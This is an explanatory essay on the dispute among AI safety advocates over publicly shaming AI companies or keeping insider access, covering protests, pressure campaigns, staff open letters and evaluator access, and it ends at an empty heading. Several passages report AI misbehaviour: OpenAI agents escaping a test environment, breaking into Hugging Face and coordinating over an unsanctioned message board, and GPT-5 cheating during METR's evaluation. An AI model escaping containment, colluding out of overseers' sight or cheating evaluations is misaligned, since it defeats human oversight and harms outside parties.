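# Whether AI safety advocates should shame AI companies or keep access to them

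## How the dispute began and who takes part

People who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, disagree about how to treat the companies building it. Some criticise the companies openly, protest at their offices and ask voters and lawmakers to restrain them. Others take jobs at the companies, test their models or advise them in private, and worry that a hostile movement would end that access. The argument is mostly about frontier companies, or labs, which build the most capable AI models, usually OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

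Insider work means seeking change by working for an institution, advising it privately or cooperating with it. Outsider work means seeking change through public criticism, protest, the press and organised constituents. Access means the jobs, meetings, use of models and private trust that let insiders influence a company or a government, and that they fear losing.

### One community, two jobs

In August 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasted AI safety advocates with environmentalists, who seldom have to worry that they will lose an oil company's friendship by criticising it. His essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) opens with an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on "capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club work on "safety", and everyone goes to the same parties. Alexander wrote that AI really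 was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest developers.

The two sides also had financial ties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, began in 2014. Shortly afterwards, Elon Musk paid for the first academic grant programme in AI safety, according to the institute's *Finances* page. He later co-founded OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who funds a good deal of safety work, was an early investor in DeepMind and later invested in Anthropic.

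*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, traced the closeness between AI safety researchers and developers to a shared belief. Both groups tend to want a technological utopia and to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, as the best way to reach it. They differ mainly on how hard it will be to give such a machine human values. According to the reply, safety researchers resemble environmentalists who want cleaner coal and pipelines that leak less, so it is unsurprising when a safety researcher joins or founds an AI company.

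Many of the same people thought that unaligned AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it, so Alexander considered whether they should copy the environmentalists and turn hostile, within the law. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarized Alexander's reasons for holding back. Criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first. Slowing American developers would give other countries the lead, and a worldwide agreement to prevent that seemed very hard to reach. Agitation would also mean "defecting" against developers who were friends of the safety community and whose friendship helped ensure that labs took safety seriously.

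Readers soon began citing Alexander as an authority against slowing AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* (March 2023), he asked them to stop. He wrote that he did not oppose a slowdown and had been trying to describe the state of the discussion, because people kept publishing calls for one without specifics.

### Grace's objection to "defection"

Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, published her answer in December 2022. She questioned whether the race that people feared losing was a race of the usual kind. In her textbook version, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds more than the other takes ten units from them, so building is always the better move. She then supposed that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten units. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, while two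 players who both abstain lose nothing. If the other side builds, a player loses six units on average by building too and ten by abstaining. The best move is to do whatever the other player does, so mutual restraint is stable if each can be confident that the other will abstain.

The result depends heavily on the chance of ruin. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 45%. Below that, the situation is an ordinary arms race again, and Alexander's worry applies. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey Grace cited put the chance of human extinction at only 5–10%. But extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building, and a larger loss lowers the threshold. Grace said she had made up the parameters, and claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

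Her reply on friendship has held up better than the model. Grace argued that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, and many agree that the danger is serious, so pressing for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She also argued that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down does not violate one. She allowed that they might still retaliate, but said that this worry should be called "we might get punished" rather than "defection", which implies that ordinary morality favors whoever is building the machine. She added that the word itself can do harm, just as a person who describes every evening with friends as cheating on a partner will eventually have a hurt partner.

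Grace also asked who "we" referred to. If campaigning by the safety community would betray the developers, Grace argued, people outside that community could campaign instead, since AI could kill them too.

This answers the moral part of Alexander's last reason but not the practical part. Neither writer had much evidence about whether companies would punish their critics or how much harm that would do. Grace did not oppose insider work, either. She guessed, with little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would lead to a decent slowdown. She doubted that the good intentions of the people switching on a dangerous machine would matter much, but wrote, "I'd still pay a lot to be in the room to try."

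### The first argument about campaigning

Within months, people outside this small circle were discussing the subject too. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gave outsiders a demand: a pause. A pause means a halt to the development of more capable AI, either by one company alone or by all of them under an agreement or law.

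Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, made the fullest early case for taking that demand to the public. She argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates were using only half of the available methods. In her view, they had specialised in insider work while AI risk was outside the Overton window, the range of political positions people can voice without being dismissed as extreme, but the risk was now inside it. In a YouGov poll taken the week after the letter, 58–61% of American adults backed a pause on AI research, depending on the wording; a replication by the think tank Rethink Priorities found 51%.

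Elmore expected outsiders to make insiders stronger. Her example was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested frontier models and depended on the companies for access. She thought that under enough outside pressure, companies might beg for such tests to placate the public and the government. She also expected a call for a pause to make lesser measures look moderate. Scholars of social movements call it a radical flank effect when a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates, and Elmore hoped they would raise it. She thought insider work had drawbacks, too. It puzzles the public, who do not expect people to help build something they call deadly, and it exposes the movement to capture by the industry that pays its salaries.

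Elmore used an example from animal advocacy to answer the fear that campaigners would spoil things for everyone else. The Good Food Institute could celebrate the meat company Tyson's investment in a clean-meat start-up while another charity, the Humane League, attacked Tyson on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access. The comparison is helpful, but model evaluators often need an AI company's permission for most of their work, whereas an animal charity can do most of its work without a meat company's permission. Elmore worried most that a politician such as Donald Trump might adopt the slogan and make the issue partisan overnight.

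Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, set out the opposing worry during an online debate on pausing AI that September, and declared his employment as a conflict of interest. He described two futures. In the first, AI safety becomes the place where the people who understand the models best want to spend their time, something like early hacker culture. When the public demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are ready to staff the institutions. In the second, AI safety grows into something like the environmental movement, with more reach and fewer experts. Machine-learning researchers are told that they are "worse than Hitler", as a friend of Ngo's was. Safety advocates block valuable alignment work for fear that it speeds up AI or invites misuse, much as environmentalists often blocked nuclear power. Ngo had in mind interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and scalable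 oversight, which seeks ways to supervise systems that humans cannot easily check. The resulting regulation is full of loopholes because the movement cared more about making a statement than about the details.

Ngo admitted that he was caricaturing, and agreed that public advocacy for strong governance could be valuable. He wanted campaigners to look for ways to get its benefits with fewer drawbacks. In the discussion that followed, he said he too would like AI development to go more slowly, and that the disagreement was more about culture than substance. One critic replied that the two futures could be told the other way round, with a technical community making progress too slowly to matter and a mass movement winning laws and moving hundreds of billions of dollars. Another disputed Ngo's claim that people were calling for a pause because they had despaired of technical research. This critic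 said they had come to expect dangerous AI sooner, and so doubted that the research would be finished in time.

Neither Elmore nor Ngo had a record of AI campaigns to draw on in 2023. She argued from other movements and from polls, while he argued from two or three incidents and a comparison. They disagree because they make different guesses about whether public demand for strong rules or people competent to write and run them will be scarce when governments finally act.

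### The groups

PauseAI, one of the campaigning groups, was already a few months old when Ngo wrote. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Sharon Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter and that the institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It said that any country could start alone, but that the pause would have to become global because no country or company will give up its advantage for long while others carry on. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists methods typical of a volunteer movement: protests, articles, social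 events, training for advocates and small grants to members.

PauseAI US, which Elmore founded and leads, is a separate organisation that combines protests with lobbying in Congress. In late 2024 it had only enough money to last until the end of the year, after the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, gave it nothing in its main round. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a grant of $200,000. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI would not. Stop AI seeks a ban on developing AGI and is best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

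The Midas Project, a small American watchdog led by Tyler Johnston, focuses on individual companies. Its main tool is the pressure campaign, a public effort to get one named company to meet a stated demand by making refusal more damaging to it.

The clearest insiders are the safety staff at AI companies. Outside evaluators such as METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, and Apollo Research are independent, but much of their work needs a company's consent. Policy institutes build similar relationships with governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names two that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which also helped pay for a fellowship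 that placed AI specialists in congressional offices.

ControlAI is an outsider to the AI companies, which it criticises freely, but close to an insider in parliaments, where it needs meetings and trust as much as any think tank does. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI start-up, and once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups and notes that it organises no demonstrations. Through its main programme, the Direct Institutional Plan, it briefs lawmakers one by one on extinction risk and asks for their public support. It is also hostile to the safety establishment, and its explanation of the plan includes more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

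The two sides also overlap in funding and people. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute, later PauseAI's main backer, at least $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020, before PauseAI existed. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is also an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford.

### An industry, a company or a person

"Hostility" in these arguments can mean three things, which carry different risks: agitating for regulation of AI, being hostile to AI companies, and showing mild disapproval of a friend who takes a job in capabilities research. Alexander's essay already included all three.

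The objection that criticism hurts careful companies most has far more force against a campaign aimed at a single company than against one for a law that pauses the whole industry. A company that has made safety promises is easier to embarrass than one that has made none, because campaigners can hold it to those promises and its staff are more likely to mind. The objection has little force against an industry-wide pause within one country, since the law would bind careful and careless companies alike, but it applies again when companies in other countries are not bound by that law.

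Criticism of individuals most directly puts friendships and recruitment at risk. At a San Francisco protest in May 2024, PauseAI supporters held signs telling OpenAI's employees to quit. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester took the stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, the chair of the trust that helps to govern Anthropic, a murderer. Ngo's story about a friend is some evidence that personal attacks drive researchers away, but very little evidence about the effect of petitioning for a law. Elmore's polls, by contrast, recorded Americans' support for a pause on AI research in general, but did not cover their views on picketing one company or shaming its employees.

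## Whether to speak out when you have access to lose

Grace and Elmore did not work for AI companies when they wrote, so they did not risk their jobs by speaking out. A safety researcher at an AI company who thinks the race should stop has something to lose by saying so. So does an evaluator who tests models with the company's permission, or an adviser who relies on private meetings.

In 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau called on researchers who had joined frontier AI companies for safety reasons to say so publicly if they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They wanted staff with influence to press their employer to allow such statements, and to tell the public if it refused. They urged everyone else to praise the researchers who spoke out and be deeply sceptical of those who kept quiet.

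They did not insist that anyone resign. They compared the situation to nuclear arms control, in which the United States kept building warheads while signalling that it wanted an agreement. An employee could likewise work hard to help one company win and still want all the companies stopped. Buteau thought this was more loyal than asking the employer alone to accept costly precautions.

### Nanda and Soares

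Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to publicly support a ban. He thought it had almost no political chance, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every other plan would fail. Apart from his doubts about the ban, he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, replied that policymakers could not tell whether the race and its dangers were real. One reason, he said, was that people at the companies never said the world would be better off without the race. He saw a great difference between admitting to "lots of risk" and asking the world to shut down every company, including one's own. He had heard from several elected officials who noticed that nobody was asking for such a shutdown.

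Nanda doubted that a few more names would help when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already spoken and the chief executives had not. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees would go that far. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but he thought 12 respected people in one lab would be enough to make the idea acceptable to discuss there, and that lab heads might eventually follow.

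Nanda said an internal memo would be a better way to change a company's culture, because it would not embarrass the company in public. Soares agreed, at least for low-profile researchers. He was more troubled by researchers who went on podcasts, talked hopefully about alignment and left listeners thinking that scientists had the problem under control.

Nanda explained why those researchers hold back. A large company lets employees talk to the media as long as it trusts them not to cause a damaging headline, so an employee who causes trouble once may not get permission again. Even causing trouble once is hard, because press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast, and its hosts want to interview other employees later. Nanda admitted that people might draw the wrong conclusions if they took his own recent interview as his full opinion, but he thought that risk was worth taking.

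Soares suggested that company researchers add a friendly aside at the start or end of an interview, saying that stopping would be better. If a company withdrew media permission over that, he would suspect it of safetywashing, which means using safety work or staff to make a company look more careful than it is. He would also doubt that its researchers had the influence they stayed for. They might do better to leave and tell the public why.

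Nanda thought this read too much into a press policy. Press officers protect the company's image, while other people choose training techniques, run security or make decisions in a crisis. Soares accepted that a first warning might just be bureaucratic habit. He advised researchers to challenge it and see whether the company backed down.

Nanda did not expect companies to fire people for such remarks, which would risk creating a martyr. He feared that senior figures would start to see safety researchers as a group as troublemakers and listen to them less. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had once agreed with him, now sided with Soares. This person remembered a "vague miasma of fear" at OpenAI about speaking publicly, which persisted even when leaving would hardly have mattered.

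Other staff disagreed with their employers in the same discussion. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone was "really bad", and wished for coordination to prevent such a race. An Anthropic employee working on capabilities said, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. The employee added that saying such things inside Anthropic had few negative social consequences. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence. Nanda considered Gao's statement obviously reasonable and much weaker than what Bagiński and Buteau wanted.

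### A break-even example

Speaking out is worthwhile if the value of a public statement exceeds the value of access multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher's access is worth 100 units and speaking out carries a 20% chance of losing it, for an expected loss of 20. If one person's statement is worth only 5, silence is better unless the risk falls below 5%.

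Soares and Nanda disagree about whether the risk of losing access is related to the value of that access. Suppose a researcher is equally likely to work for a tolerant company or an intolerant one. The tolerant company would punish the researcher for speaking out 5% of the time, and access to it is worth 100, so the expected loss is 5. The intolerant company would do so 60% of the time, but it ignores its safety staff anyway, so access is worth only 10 and the expected loss is 6. The average expected loss is 5.5, and speaking out is justified at either company if its value as a signal is 8.

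If a company's strictness about the press is unrelated to its willingness to listen, as Nanda's picture of a bureaucracy suggests, the researcher faces an average risk of 32.5% of losing access worth an average of 55. The expected loss is almost 18, so the researcher should stay quiet. Soares's argument therefore works only if a company's treatment of dissent is a fairly good guide to how it treats safety advice.

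Nanda also worries that speaking out could hurt safety researchers in general. If one statement reduces the influence of 50 colleagues by 1% each, and each colleague's access is also worth 100 units, the loss is another 50 units. Colleagues then bear most of the total loss, and they may reasonably want a say in the decision.

Joint statements change several of these numbers. Twelve people speaking separately gain 60 units in total, against an expected loss of 240. If they sign a single statement, the company will find it harder to punish them all, so suppose the risk falls to 5% each and the total expected loss to 60. The statement may also attract attention that none of them would get alone. If that makes the signal worth 150, the group comes out 90 ahead, and is still ahead after subtracting the 50-unit loss to colleagues. But the signatories have to agree on the wording, and if that weakens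 the statement, the signal is worth less.

### What happened when staff spoke together

In June 2024, soon after the press exposed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the freedom to criticise their companies. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

Two years later, far more people signed an open letter under their own names. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. An early tally, based on LinkedIn's employee numbers, estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario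 Amodei, signed, and so did Nanda, who wrote that ensuring the option of a slowdown was "obviously good".

That is more than 24 times Nanda's figure of 50, but it does not refute him, because he was estimating how many employees would ask the world to shut their companies down. This letter asked only for preparations and did not mention extinction. Soares welcomed it as progress but called it "softpedaling", and would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. As thezvi noted, the letter would have lost a lot of signatures if it had used the word "stop".

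The signatories also took much less risk than people had assumed in the 2025 discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lawmakers can learn from such a letter that the companies are worried, but they learn less about what employees would say against their employer's wishes.

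Recent events probably did much to make the letter possible. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June, Anthropic had said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026). That was close to what Soares had wanted lab heads to say. One participant in the 2025 discussion had predicted this pattern, arguing that people changed their minds after ChatGPT because they saw what it could do, not because a few brave insiders spoke up. Years of warnings may still have helped people interpret the break-in.

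Some employees went much further than the letter. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

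These cases suggest that an Anthropic employee can now be very blunt in public. They are weaker evidence about Google, and they cannot rule out the loss Nanda feared most, because an executive can stop asking for someone's advice without leaving a public record.

Coxon did what Soares had recommended for researchers who cannot speak freely, and gave up his Anthropic shares. Fortune (2026) observed that this protected him from accusations of profiting from the company he condemned. His message contained few details, and some critics said it did more harm than good. Fortune suggested that its vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to voice discomfort without having to prove a case.

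### What access has bought

Keeping quiet makes sense only if access is worth something. The easiest promise to measure came in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* called one of the company's most high-profile safety teams. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received the promised share. Its leaders had about as much access as safety researchers can get, but that access did not secure the resources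 that OpenAI had publicly promised.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has lasted longer, but Anthropic has rewritten it. The policy ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, and in 2023 it included a promise to pause training or delay release if capabilities outpaced the company's safety procedures. Critics later complained that Anthropic had trained models at one risk level before defining the warning signs for the next. They also objected that its protections against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, no longer covered theft by employees with access to the weights. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said*, an online archive of statements, records that Anthropic has also dropped a pledge never to train a model without safety guarantees.

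Such policies still have some value. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise, along with similar ones from OpenAI and Meta, in a letter demanding that all three companies pause. OpenAI interrupted some training after the Hugging Face break-in. It also judged that a new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety rules, and restricted it with extra precautions, though Altman still planned to release it soon. Safety staff may deserve some credit, but the break-in also gave OpenAI its own strong reasons to act.

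Access has also given outside evaluators a closer look at the models. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

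The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of whether an evaluator in that position will go easy on the company, as might be expected. In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what two people working for METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found during six days on OpenAI's premises. They reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared, unsanctioned message board. They also said that OpenAI had removed no information important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

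An evaluator with privileged access can still publish something very embarrassing, but in this case OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in and agreed to let the investigators in. A harder test would be an evaluator discovering a problem that the company wanted to hide. One critic complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The critic wanted a law requiring access after serious incidents. The Decoder reported that METR itself has asked for independent researchers to conduct such investigations or at least review them. A legal right to access would largely remove the evaluator's dilemma, since a company could no longer punish criticism by refusing it.

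### Shaming individuals

Bagiński and Buteau wanted outsiders to judge company researchers by whether they spoke honestly, but Elmore judges them for working there at all. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its model Claude, and published a long explanation of his decision. Elmore called him a "sellout" on X and described the explanation as "grade A cope".

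In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated a double-digit chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He was joining Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way he could help. He tentatively judged that the world is better with Anthropic than without it, mainly because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, but he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do them at great commercial cost.

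Carlsmith also addressed safetywashing, though not by that name. He worried that his move to Anthropic would signal more approval of the company than he felt, and said he was writing partly to prevent this. Anthropic would have to approve his public writing about his work there. He could otherwise write freely, as long as he spoke only for himself and kept its press office informed. If he could not write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

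This is nearly what Bagiński and Buteau had asked outsiders to praise. One reader called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and posted damaging quotations from it. If people who explain their doubts get as much contempt as people who hide them, or more because their explanations can be quoted against them, shaming gives the next recruit a reason to say nothing.

Elmore went further in a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good they can. She said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her "if you want to spill dirt or need help leaving". She told readers they should be ashamed of their complicity. One reader replied that he had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, and did not think it wise to write off people like him. Another cited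 a survey in which 60% of the forum's users wanted AGI never to be built or wanted a pause, either immediately or after some trigger, while 5% wanted to speed AI up. Many of the people she was leaving already agreed with much of her cause, but a good number were still friendly with company staff, and she objected to that.

Shame might reduce recruitment by making a well-paid job less respectable. But the people most likely to turn the job down would be those who care most about the safety community's opinion, so a company might end up with safety staff who worry less about extinction. Elmore could reply that a company with no respected safety researchers would find it harder to look responsible. Nanda doubted that even a mass resignation would have this effect, because companies could present ordinary work on making models follow instructions as alignment research, and few policymakers would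 know the difference.

People inside the companies already face social pressure not to speak out. Buteau described private conversations in which friends said they would lose face with colleagues if they publicly supported an international agreement. Disapproval from outside the companies could offset that pressure. But one participant in the 2025 discussion warned that a norm of speaking out would turn into pressure to make extreme statements, and lawmakers would have little reason to trust statements that researchers made to avoid losing friends.

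There is very little evidence on the effects of public shaming. Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* cites the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who had some sympathy for Carlsmith until Elmore's criticism made him wonder whether he was being too forgiving. Carlsmith took the job anyway. Coxon attributed his resignation to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not mention pressure from friends or campaigners. Neither Elmore nor her critics have produced figures on how many people turned down or left jobs at AI companies because of public shaming, or on how many kept quiet for fear of it.

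## How to campaign against a company, and what it can cost

Tyler Johnston ran campaigns for the Humane League, an animal charity, before he founded the Midas Project and brought the same method there. He has summed up a company's response to a pressure campaign as an inequality, in which the company gives in if it expects holding out to cost at least as much as giving in. He called this an oversimplification, since executives sometimes just want to do the right thing and nobody can estimate the cost of bad publicity very well. But he thought it explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and those that did not.

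In farming, campaigners can threaten a food company with losses greater than the cost of giving in. A company that switches to cage-free eggs pays a low double-digit percentage more for one ingredient, and can roughly predict the total. Campaigners don't need many people to make a larger threat. According to *THL's David and Goliath Story*, the Humane League had only about 100 to 200 active volunteers nationwide, though it had pushed hundreds of large American companies into cage-free policies.

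Johnston worried in 2023 that AI would be different, because a company that falls even slightly behind in a race for such a valuable technology might lose far more than any campaign could cost it. If he was right, campaigns would be likely to win concessions that cost companies little, but not to get a company to slow down.

### The steps

A campaigner first chooses a target. The Midas Project's first, in 2024, was Cognition, a start-up that sells the coding agent Devin. Johnston thought Cognition was building something risky, was well behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. One critic objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so a win would do little about the most dangerous systems. Johnston largely agreed, but wanted to gather supporters before campaigning against larger companies. Animal groups had worked this way, starting with local restaurants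 that served foie gras and moving up to McDonald's.

Next, the campaigner documents a broken promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker recorded which of them did. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, then missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version. The Midas Project publicised the lapse, and xAI published a finished framework in August. By then xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires a framework, so the tracker may have had little influence. The OpenAI Files, which the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released in June 2025, was much broader, covering OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' honesty and its safety culture.

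The campaign then makes one demand, specific enough that everyone can see whether the company has met it. "Cage-free" has an agreed industry standard, but in 2023 nobody had settled what an outside audit of an AI model should test or who should do it. Animal groups had faced a similar problem with chicken breeds, and got companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. Johnston wanted AI companies to make the same promise about safety tests, but no certifier existed to approve them.

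If the company refuses, the campaign escalates, for instance from private meetings to petitions, advertisements and protests. Thorbjørn Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal charity Anima International, thinks most campaigners should wait longer before escalating. He explained on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp why threatening a big campaign can be counterproductive.

The campaign stops when the company agrees to the demand, but somebody still has to check that the company keeps its word. Schiønning wrote that a commitment means nothing if the company doesn't keep it. Food companies have a good record of keeping theirs. By one count, almost 1,000 had gone cage-free, or 88% of those whose deadlines had passed.

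The Cognition campaign achieved less. It asked the company to test for dangerous capabilities, and Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product. Johnston wrote in a funding application for The Midas Project that the campaign had not yet been strong enough.

### Turning a promise into a legal duty

A law can greatly increase the penalty for breaking a promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

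The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and said it believed this one could not. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies, not a definitive test, for such autonomy.

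That admission supports the Midas Project's fallback argument, that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It does not prove a violation, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Johnston himself also pointed out a weakness in the law, which lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A company that fears complaints could therefore promise less in its plan.

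### What companies have conceded

OpenAI's quickest retreat came in May 2024, after Vox reported that it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former staff from them. A journalist and a few former employees achieved this without an organised campaign, but the case fits Johnston's inequality well. OpenAI lost very little by dropping the terms, while keeping them would have angered current employees, whose equity was also at stake.

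A year later, OpenAI gave up something more valuable, its plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. It announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, after an open letter from former employees and academics and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have gone to court over the plan, and Musk was already suing, so public criticism was only one of several pressures.

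*Tyler Johnston's Shortform* asked people to write to the two attorneys general, who rarely hear from the public in this way. Johnston did not expect them to block OpenAI's conversion, but thought scrutiny might change the terms. He was roughly right, as OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025 with the nonprofit formally in control.

AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, had much less to show. Its creator, Stein-Perlman, relaunched it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he said he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman thought the numbers were still much better than nothing, which may be true for a reader comparing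 companies. But a company cannot see from a low percentage what it must do to end the criticism, the way it can from a missing document on the Seoul Tracker.

### Quoting executives against themselves

In 2023, ControlAI ran advertisements against AI companies' voluntary safety policies, quoting AI leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston objected in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. He thought it was good for executives to speak openly about extinction and for companies to publish safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners used these statements and policies against them, executives might say less and companies might publish less, while companies that had never admitted any danger might escape attention.

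He preferred the approach of Mercy for Animals, which publicly praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare. The charity wanted other companies to see that they would get credit for moving first, though it presumably did not think one promise had absolved Popeyes.

One commenter, who leaned towards Johnston's view, replied that the public has a right to know. If executives think their product has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the commenter argued, people will reasonably ask why they are building it, and the advertisements only bring that question to more people. The commenter added that ControlAI would think the companies had already broken any truce by building dangerous systems. Another reader thought executives would keep talking whatever campaigners did, because anyone who went quiet would let others control the debate.

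So far, executives have kept talking publicly about AI's risks. In its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the filing is weak evidence of whether campaigns discourage them from speaking candidly by choice. The filing did cause trouble for Anthropic. Protesters quoted it, and Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that prominent supporters of faster AI development joined others in calling the company disingenuous about safety.

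Johnston makes a stronger, narrower point that groups should not attack improvements others are trying to win. He had campaigned for cage-free eggs while groups such as PETA called them a scam, and in his experience those attacks only spread the myth that the reform was meaningless. He didn't mind if some groups never offered praise. The reader who had defended more pressure changed his mind about such attacks and retracted his comment.

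### Marches, occupations and hunger strikes

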